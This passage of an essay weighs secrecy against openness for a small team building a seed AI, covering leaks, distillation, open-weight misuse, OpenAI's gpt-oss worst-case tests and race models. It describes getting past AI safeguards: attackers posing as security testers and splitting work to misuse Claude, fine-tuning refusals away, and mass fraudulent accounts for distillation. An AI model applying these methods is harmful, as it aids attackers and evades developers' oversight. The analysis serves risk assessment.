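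Meta could not get the weights back, but the leak did not matter for long, because in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2, a better model. The first Llama was also barely a secret, since Meta had been sending copies to outside researchers. These leaks are better evidence of the danger of sharing with selected outsiders than of how well ten people could keep a secret.

Linwei Ding's case is closer to what a closed team has to fear. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models. Ding founded a company in China in 2023 while still working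 at Google, and downloaded the files to a personal computer that December, shortly before leaving.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered about $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network.

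Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This is bad news for closed teams, because even a disorganised thief was able to copy files from Google for a year, and the sentence came more than three years after the last upload. Other insiders have fared worse in court. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes the case of Peter Williams, who was sentenced to 87 months in February 2026 for selling an employer's trade secrets. A sentence like that may deter other insiders, but the buyer still knows the secrets.

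### Copying a model through its answers

A company can keep its weights on its own computers and still sell access to the model. In 2023, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quoted OpenAI as saying that it gave outsiders access this way so that its weights and source code "remain controlled". But customers can train another model to imitate the answers they receive, a method called distillation. They send the model many questions, collect the answers, and fine-tune their own model on the pairs.

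Outsiders can copy some of a closed model's abilities very cheaply by training another model on its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The work cost less than $600. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than Llama had, but it was still far weaker than the best closed models. A copier needs a decent model to start with and learns only what the answers contain, which usually doesn't include how the original developer trained its model.

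In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month. No court had tested these claims when they were made. If they are true, some of what closed laboratories know has already reached the public, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights.

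One of RAND's SL3 measures limits how many questions a customer can ask with the same login, but somebody with thousands of logins can get around it. The developer can close the accounts when it finds them, but by then whoever is copying the model has the answers. The only complete defence is to keep outsiders from using the model, which a company with customers can't do. The team of ten can, at least until it needs revenue or wants outsiders to test the system.

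### Independent rediscovery

A secret can also lose its value without a leak, if someone else makes the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way to send coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997, but the secret lost its value after four years, when Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who had found the same method independently, published it in 1977. The method became a foundation of internet security.

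AI companies may get less time than that. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had trained it. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, so DeepSeek may not have worked out the method entirely on its own. Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and work out for themselves. A training trick that leaves no trace in the finished model would be harder to guess.

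If AI systems could reinvent methods on request, few ideas would stay secret for long. In May 2026 researchers published 140 tasks that each ask an AI agent to improve one component of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. The agents they tested were far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones.

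On that evidence, withholding an idea still gives a team a real advantage over a rival that relies on AI agents alone, though an actual rival would also have human researchers. A team probably also loses less by leaking a description of an idea than by leaking the working code.

Some evidence, however, suggests that AI is getting better at coming up with new ideas. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two earlier models mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable, a newer model from Anthropic, introduced new ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* leaves open how quickly more targeted training could overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgement. Anyone planning to keep an idea secret for five years should assume that AI will be much better at finding it by then.

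A closed team can also help its rivals by publishing an impressive score, even if it hides its method. Rivals then know that a better method exists, and they may keep looking for it when they would otherwise have given up. AI agents get much the same hint in a test designed by the company Prime Intellect, where they are given an ordinary training script and know only that a better method exists.

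### How long the secret has to last

Whether these failures defeat the case for closure depends on how long the team needs to keep its work secret. If the concern is that one altered copy could do enormous harm, the work must stay secret indefinitely, or at least until somebody has built defences that make such a copy harmless. A delay of months or a few years could be enough if the team only needs time to finish its safeguards before anyone else can run a similar system.

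If each person who knows the design had a 1% chance per year of leaking it (an invented figure, for illustration), a team of ten would have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for one year, 61% for five years and 13% for twenty. If the team lost and replaced two members each year, the chance of lasting five years would drop to about 50%, because those who left would still know the design. A laboratory in which 500 people knew the secret would have less than a 1% chance of keeping it for even a year. These estimates exclude theft by outsiders and rediscovery.

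General progress also limits how long a secret method can keep a team ahead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret method that halves a team's computing needs puts it about eight months ahead, and one that cuts them to a tenth puts it a little over two years ahead. The estimate comes from a period when most laboratories published their methods, so secrets may last longer if laboratories now publish less.

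Permanent secrecy therefore seems unachievable for a design that anyone badly wants. Temporary secrecy seems feasible for a small team, and advocates of a closed project should argue for that instead. It works best if a fast takeoff follows soon after the team succeeds, because the team then has to keep the secret for only a little longer than the development period. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and any such takeoff. If he was right, a closed team would have to keep its secret long after everyone knew it was worth stealing.

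The team of ten's one advantage for now is that hardly anyone believes in its design. States reserve SL5 attacks for a handful of top priorities, and a half-built seed AI with one working component is not one of them. The team will lose that protection once its system does something impressive.

The time a team gains through secrecy is useful only if the team uses it to reduce the danger. A team that keeps its design secret for an extra year and spends the year adding features has only delayed the danger.

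### What secrecy costs a small team

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the main way to protect an idea is to divide it so that each person knows only the part they work on. A large laboratory can do this, with some difficulty. Ten people who are still settling a basic design can't, because they need to argue about how all of it fits together. Yudkowsky wanted a tightly knit team for that reason, but anyone who defects from such a team can take the whole design with them.

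The stronger precautions would be hard on a team of ten. At the fourth of the five levels for protecting ideas, staff must report their relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. At the fifth, they can't work on the ideas from home, and may live on site. The fourth level also forbids coding assistants that run on another company's computers. A small team that uses agents from Anthropic or OpenAI to write its routine code sends that code to a larger AI developer. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, but that model would usually be weaker, and would be available only because another developer chose to release it.

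Secrecy also slows hiring. The team has to ask candidates to join before they have seen the design and to give up publishing, which many researchers need for their careers. Apple, known for its secrecy, had enough trouble attracting AI researchers that it began letting them publish in 2016. A team of ten has less money than Apple to offer instead. It also has to hire more carefully, because someone who leaves after six months will still know the design.

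Secrecy also limits the advice a closed team can get. The team can show its design to a few experts in confidence, but it has to pick them in advance, and it may never have heard of the person who could have spotted its worst mistake.

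## Whether releasing the code lets dangerous groups build their own version

A closed team fears that outsiders would misuse its design or run it before it was safe. The best-known statement of this worry appeared in December 2015, days after OpenAI announced its founding. OpenAI's co-chairs, Musk and Sam Altman, had told an interviewer that they wanted AI to be widespread. When the interviewer asked whether this would help someone like "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor.

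Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, was less worried about malicious people than about people who rush. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do and would win if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that Dr. Good would have the advantage, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes the basic principles of AI and then spends years on testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on at once, so the pace of AI research would depend on "the most careless person in the world".

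Musk forwarded the essay to OpenAI's other founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, replied on January 2, 2016, in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He agreed with Alexander that if takeoff is fast and making an AI safe adds to the difficulty of building it, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

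The argument has four premises:

1. A release gives other groups most of what they need to build the system.
2. Some of those groups are hostile or careless.
3. An unsafe system takes less time to finish than a safe one.
4. Once an unsafe system is running, nobody can respond in time.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. Someone who thought each was 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a 24% chance that all four are true, which is a high risk for an irreversible disaster.

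### What a group would still need

Releasing the code may not give a group most of what it needs, because the group would also need powerful hardware. Sutskever's email implies this objection, since the unscrupulous builder he describes has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Hibbard (2016) made it directly to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing on a scale that only a few institutions could afford, so most people who downloaded the design could do little with it.

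How much hardware matters depends on what AI turns out to be like. In *Is this safe/prudent ?*, a post to the Extropians mailing list on future technology, Sandberg (2003) asked whether an AI can rapidly improve itself, whether it must be very complex before it can start, and how powerful people expect the result to be. He thought that if self-improvement is possible and the starting threshold is high, amateurs are unlikely to succeed, and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project will win. Spreading the source code then matters little, except that experts can criticise it. If the threshold is low, a small group needs only brains or luck to succeed. Sandberg thought spreading the code made sense in that case only for someone who expected AI to be almost certainly safe or to disrupt the world only slightly. He said he would be "seriously worried" if he believed the threshold was low.

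Sandberg treated the threshold as a fixed property of AI, but a release can lower it. If the hard part is finding the right design, the first team's code gives everyone else that design. If the hard part is paying for an enormous training run, publishing the code doesn't remove that obstacle. Publishing the weights does, because the developer has already paid for the training. A high threshold is therefore reassuring only if the release doesn't include whatever is hard to obtain.

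A group that has the design but must train its own version has to wait until it can afford the training. If the cost of reproducing a given system falls by a factor of *r* each year, and the group has 1/*k* of the original developer's money, the wait is ln *k* / ln *r* years. With a hundredth of the money, the group waits about 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, and 2 years if they fall tenfold. With a tenth of the money, it waits half as long in each case.

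Measured rates of improvement in training are closer to threefold a year. One estimate is that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, which would put the poorer group 4.4 years behind. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing every year, the delay would fall to about 3.5 years.

Figures from the research group Epoch AI allow a rough check on how fast the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 141 with less than a quarter of the training computation. That implies the computation needed fell at least 1.8-fold a year, and the real rate must have been higher, because gpt-oss-120b was a much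 better model. A group that closely follows another developer may do better than the general trend. In May 2025 DeepSeek's updated R1 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, with roughly an eighth of the estimated training computation. These estimates understate the computation needed to reproduce a model, because they leave out failed experiments and any larger model whose answers were used in training.

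Using a finished model costs far less than building one. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one full-length attempt at a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively.

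A group that can download the weights needs a few dollars to a few thousand dollars, while a group that must train its own model might have to wait four years. The same would be true of a published seed AI that ran on modest hardware.

### Who would build it

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that hostile groups would make much use of a public design. They observed that textbooks and the internet already explain many dangerous technologies, yet the many existing terrorist groups make "scant use" of this information. They thought the reason was mostly sociological, since the people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into a working system. They admitted that nobody could say how strong this protection was, or even how safe the world already was.

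The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money. It made the nerve gas sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed despite years of work. A hostile group can recruit skilled people but may still do the work badly.

The shortage of competent terrorists is only partly reassuring. A capable AI can supply some of the skill that such groups lack, which a chemistry textbook could not. The shortage also applies only to terrorists, while Dr. Amoral is a good engineer with ordinary ambitions. Companies, governments and hobbyists regularly turn published research into working systems. If a design is dangerous when run without enough care, a shortage of competent terrorists does little to reduce the risk.

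### Many separate decisions to launch

By 2010, people had made a related argument about who decides whether the safeguards are good enough to switch the system on. A team that keeps the code to itself makes that decision alone. Once the code is public, every group able to run it decides separately, perhaps after changing the system's goals, and the hastiest group can switch it on even if all the others would wait.

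If each holder of the code independently has a 1% chance of launching an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does is 1% with one holder, about 10% with ten, and 63% with a hundred.

These holders could do harm without being malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. Whether the step happens then depends on the most optimistic person, and the more people there are, the more that person is likely to overestimate its value.

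Suppose a step has a true value of −1 and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

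The unilateralist's curse applies to publishing an AI's code as well as to launching the AI. If ten people share a half-built seed AI, any of them could post the code, so without some agreement the most enthusiastic supporter of openness effectively decides for everyone. The same is true of separate teams that have found the same design. Requiring everyone to agree before a release creates the opposite problem, because one overly pessimistic member can block a release that would do good.

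Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position talk to each other first or, if they can't, act only when their own estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In one version of their model, the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, and that people who understand their situation can correct for it. Careful researchers might do so, but somebody who downloads the code to win a race probably won't.

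The 63% figure also assumes that the holders decide independently. Real holders would not, because they would all have the same code and see the same warnings and news. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the design looks so dangerous that nobody launches it, and a 10% chance that it looks safe enough for each holder to have a 10% chance of launching it. Each holder's overall chance of launching is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the hundred holders launches it falls from 63% to about 10%.

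Publication also adds less harm when every group makes the same mistake. If a design looks safe to everyone but is not, the original team would probably have launched it anyway. But one reckless group with the code can make the others more reckless, because a group that would have waited may hurry when it hears that another is nearly ready.

### Whether the careless would finish first

Hibbard's main answer to the danger of open code was that good and competent people should outcompete the others. He expected AI to appear first in a liberal democracy, where an informed public could press the government to give a safe project far more resources than any malicious group could find. The good AIs could then work to prevent bad ones.

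A careful team's superior resources give it a lead over a careless group only on work the group still has to do. Suppose the careful team needs five years to build a system and two more to make it safe, so it launches after seven. The careless group works at half the speed and skips the safety work, so it would need ten years on its own. If the careful team publishes everything it has after *t* years and then stops publishing, the group does the remaining work at half speed and finishes 10 − *t* years from the start. It therefore launches first if the careful team publishes after more than three years. If the careful team keeps publishing throughout development, the group can launch after five years, while the careful team is still testing.

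That last case changes very little if the careless group is ten times slower than the careful team. The group would need fifty years to build the system on its own, but it can still copy the completed one in year five. Hibbard's reply works if good AIs are already running and can stop the bad one, but in this example none are running yet because their builders are being careful.

The example also suggests that releasing code early in development is less dangerous than releasing a complete but untested system, so long as the team stops publishing in time. The example leaves out any help the careful team gets from outsiders. If that help cut the safety work from two years to almost nothing, the careless group would have hardly any lead even under open development.

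An unsafe system may not be much quicker to build than a safe one. Even a careless group wants an AI that does roughly what it asks, and training a language model to follow instructions is part of what makes the model useful. Such a group can skip the years of checking for rare and disastrous failures, but it still needs that training.

### Whether anyone could respond in time

Alexander conceded that if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, there will be many roughly equal AIs and OpenAI's plan "makes the most sense". He expected a fast takeoff instead, partly because of evolutionary history. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only some tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If small improvements near the human level have such large effects, a controllable system could become uncontrollable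 within weeks. Nobody would have time to use their own copy against it, and people would have learned little about it from testing the earlier version.

Hibbard thought progress would be gradual up to human level, which would give the public years to get used to weaker AIs and argue about them. In his 2016 reply he added that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing, and knowledge takes time to gain because it requires interaction with the world. An early human-level system would also be hard to hide because it would use so much computing. Governments could find secret projects with the help of other AIs, and stop them.

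So far Hibbard has been mostly right about the pace. Hundreds of millions of people have used a succession of improving models, and politicians argue about them. Progress has not been smooth, though. AISI reported that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Nobody can tell from this what will happen once a system can do most of the work of improving itself, which is when Alexander expected trouble.

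Hibbard's plan for detecting secret projects also depends on what the project is doing. Training a model on thousands of processors is easier to detect because it uses a lot of electricity and the group has to buy the chips from someone. A group that runs a downloaded model on a few rented servers looks like any other customer.

Defenders may also have less time than they are used to. Developers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that model could strike in the days between the fix and the update, a delay that used to be short enough to protect users. This example is far from a takeoff, and Firefox's developers can shorten the delay.

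Alexander compared publishing an AI design to sending every household instructions for a nuclear weapon that explodes if anyone builds it slightly wrong. Hibbard had already rejected nuclear analogies in *Open Source AI*, partly because nuclear weapons are useful only for killing, and partly because AI, unlike a bomb, can be used to stop others from building it. This second difference helps whoever builds AI first, so it supports Hibbard if the careful builders are ahead and Alexander if they are not.

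### How much a release adds

For most real releases, other people already have something like the released system, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. A better question is how much the release adds to what people could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this the marginal risk, which they define as how much open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technology, such as web search.

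*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists the six steps of their method. Applied to fraudulent emails, an analyst would:

1. Say who would send the emails and to whom.
2. Measure how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. Look at existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Find evidence of how much worse an open model would make things.
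5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most of it had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. Some studies, for example, showed that a model would give dangerous information but did not check whether a search engine would too. The evidence was therefore too weak to show whether open models are safe, though people on both sides have sometimes read the paper as finding that they are. Kapoor and colleagues did think the risk was low in a few cases, including the automated search for software flaws. That judgement was about the models of early 2024 and fits later models poorly. They had warned that the risk would change as models and defences did.

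The framework is a poor fit for the group Alexander feared most, because it covers deliberate misuse and Dr. Amoral means no harm. It is also designed for the usual case, where each new model resembles several others. No existing model resembles a working seed AI, so the marginal risk of publishing the first one would be nearly the whole risk.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which simulated an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could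 not build a comparable model from scratch.

They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking version hardly improved. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

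OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged gpt-oss-120b, even after extra training, to be below the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had earlier judged o3 to be below that level too. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

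This was a much better test than counting refusals, but its gaps could make the release look either more or less dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, so those models were probably closer to gpt-oss than the scores suggest. But a real attacker might have better data or tools, or might restore the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out at the start. The researchers did not try to maximise the model's capacity for self-improvement because they thought it was nowhere near dangerous in that respect, though that would be the first thing to test in a seed AI.

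Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases can together reach a dangerous level even if each adds very little to what is already available. If every new open model were 5% more capable than the last, each developer could truthfully say that its release changed almost nothing, but after fifteen releases the best open model would be about twice as capable as at the start.

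Open models have improved quickly since gpt-oss. In the summer of 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) published a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model.

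### Misuse so far

People have misused open models that generate text and open models that generate images. In 2023 criminals could buy WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails that its seller said was based on the open model GPT-J. The same year the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found thousands of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on a single dark-web forum. Offenders were making such images with open models that they could alter and run offline, where no company could see or stop them.

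In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed model, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers and splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. Keeping the weights private did not stop a hostile group from using the model, but it did let Anthropic detect the attack, close the accounts and warn the victims. Nobody could have done that if the attackers had been running an open model on their own machines.

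Counting published cases of misuse is a poor way to compare open and closed models. Closed developers can monitor how people use their models, and they publish reports on what they find. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, developers of open models by default can't see how people use theirs. Misuse of open models is discovered mainly when the results are public, such as abusive images posted on a forum. A competent group that used one to plan an attack might leave no sign of it. Published cases show that abuse of open models is real and lasting, but not which kind of model has done more harm. No rogue group is known to have built a transformative system from either.

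### How far open models lag

A hostile group does not have to reproduce a closed model if somebody else soon gives away one that is just as good. Several researchers have estimated this delay by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI did so for general ability, while AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked at hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on tests with public questions to results on tests with private questions.

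| Source | What it compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
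| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 sets of tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The last row suggests that public tests overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers tune the models for those tests. The true lag may also be longer than any of these figures, because closed laboratories have unreleased models and Raschka counts only those the public can use. The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Among the models Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. In hacking, the gap AISI reported had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

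These delays are much shorter than the four years in the cost example. A group with a hundredth of a leading laboratory's money would have to wait four years to train a model as good as today's best, but it will probably be able to download an equivalent one before next summer. Most of the protection that computing costs seemed to offer disappears once a single well-funded developer publishes its weights.

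This weakens the case for restraint by any one laboratory, since keeping an ordinary model closed withholds its abilities from hostile groups for only some months. But AISI describes those months as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have equally good ones. The lag between closed and open models would also grow quickly if Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and a few others stopped publishing weights, and the cost of training would matter again.

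The ten people with their half-built seed AI are in a different position, because no other developer is a few months behind them with the same design. If the design is as good as they hope, publishing it would give hostile and careless groups something that nobody else was about to release.

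## How openness affects a race between projects

A project that is well ahead of its rivals can stop to test its system and still launch first. If it needs six months to finish its safeguards, a one-year lead gives it enough time. With a two-month lead, it has to launch with unfinished safeguards or let a rival go first, and the rival may have skipped safeguards altogether. A lead is therefore useful even to people who don't care about winning, as long as the project uses it for testing.

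Bostrom argued that openness shrinks the leading project's lead. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front near the end of the race. He considered a hypothetical case in which a method for controlling the AI takes six months to build and test after everything else works. The developers may be unable to do this work earlier, because it may depend on the details of the nearly finished system. In a close race, a team that takes those six months may be overtaken by a less careful one.

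Making a system safe can also make it perform worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a team with a long lead could use the slow version while it looked for something better, but a team with rivals close behind probably could not.

### Bostrom's counter-considerations

Openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was Musk's reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom found this attractive but saw that openness could also make it more likely that a very small group ends up in control, if the last step is an idea rather than a purchase of hardware. Large groups have a disproportionate advantage when every group has to discover everything for itself, but if everyone shares ideas and the winner adds one last insight, a group's chance of winning may be roughly proportional to its size. Suppose a laboratory of 1,000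 people competes with a hundred groups of ten. If the chance of winning grows with the square of a group's size, the laboratory wins 99% of the time. If it is proportional to size, the laboratory wins half the time and one or another of the small groups wins the other half.

He also doubted that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. Developers who all start from the same public code may build systems with the same flaw. And he observed that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

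Bostrom's most hopeful point was that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. OpenAI promised something of this kind in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with a careful project that got close to AGI first and help it instead. A developer can make such a promise without publishing code, but it only works if rivals believe it. Bostrom still judged that closer competition would, on the whole, increase the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

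### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

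The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own choice. Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 that know nobody's capability, not even their own. They choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by *εs*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The team therefore benefits from cutting whenever *s* is above one half, so both teams keep cutting until *s* reaches one half, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

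If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 again, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by dropping its own safety below 0.2, and it would rather take that gamble than lose. When *µ* is also 1, two teams' capabilities differ by a third on average, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

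The table gives the chance of disaster in four cases, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always makes the outcome safer, and so does a wider range of capability, because skimping on safety then gains a team relatively little. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and the range is wide. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the outcome is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their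 rivals'. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to gamble.

### What openness changes in the model

Publishing code narrows the gaps in capability between projects. If it halves every gap in the table's first row, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83% when every project knows how its capability compares with the others', and from 50% to 75% when none does.

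The effect of releasing code depends on which team releases it. If the second-placed team does, the teams below catch up with it, but the leader keeps the same lead and can be just as careful, at least until those teams start improving on the code. If the leader releases its code, it loses its lead, and in the model its safety falls to zero.

Publishing test results has a different effect, because it tells rivals where they stand without helping them catch up. The model gives a much clearer reason to withhold code than to withhold results. Ignorance makes the race very safe only in the column where teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. The team of ten is still in that position, since it doesn't know whether its design works, but it will find out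 from its own tests whether or not it publishes them. For a team that already knows what its system can do, publishing means moving from the table's fifth column to its sixth, which makes no difference in the first two rows, lowers the risk in the third and raises it in the fourth.

Openness might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to build trust. When everyone's capability is known, the danger for a given number of teams depends on the ratio of *µ* to *e*, so a release that halves both the capability gaps and the enmity leaves the danger unchanged. Much of the disagreement about openness and racing is about which would fall further, and the model can't settle that.

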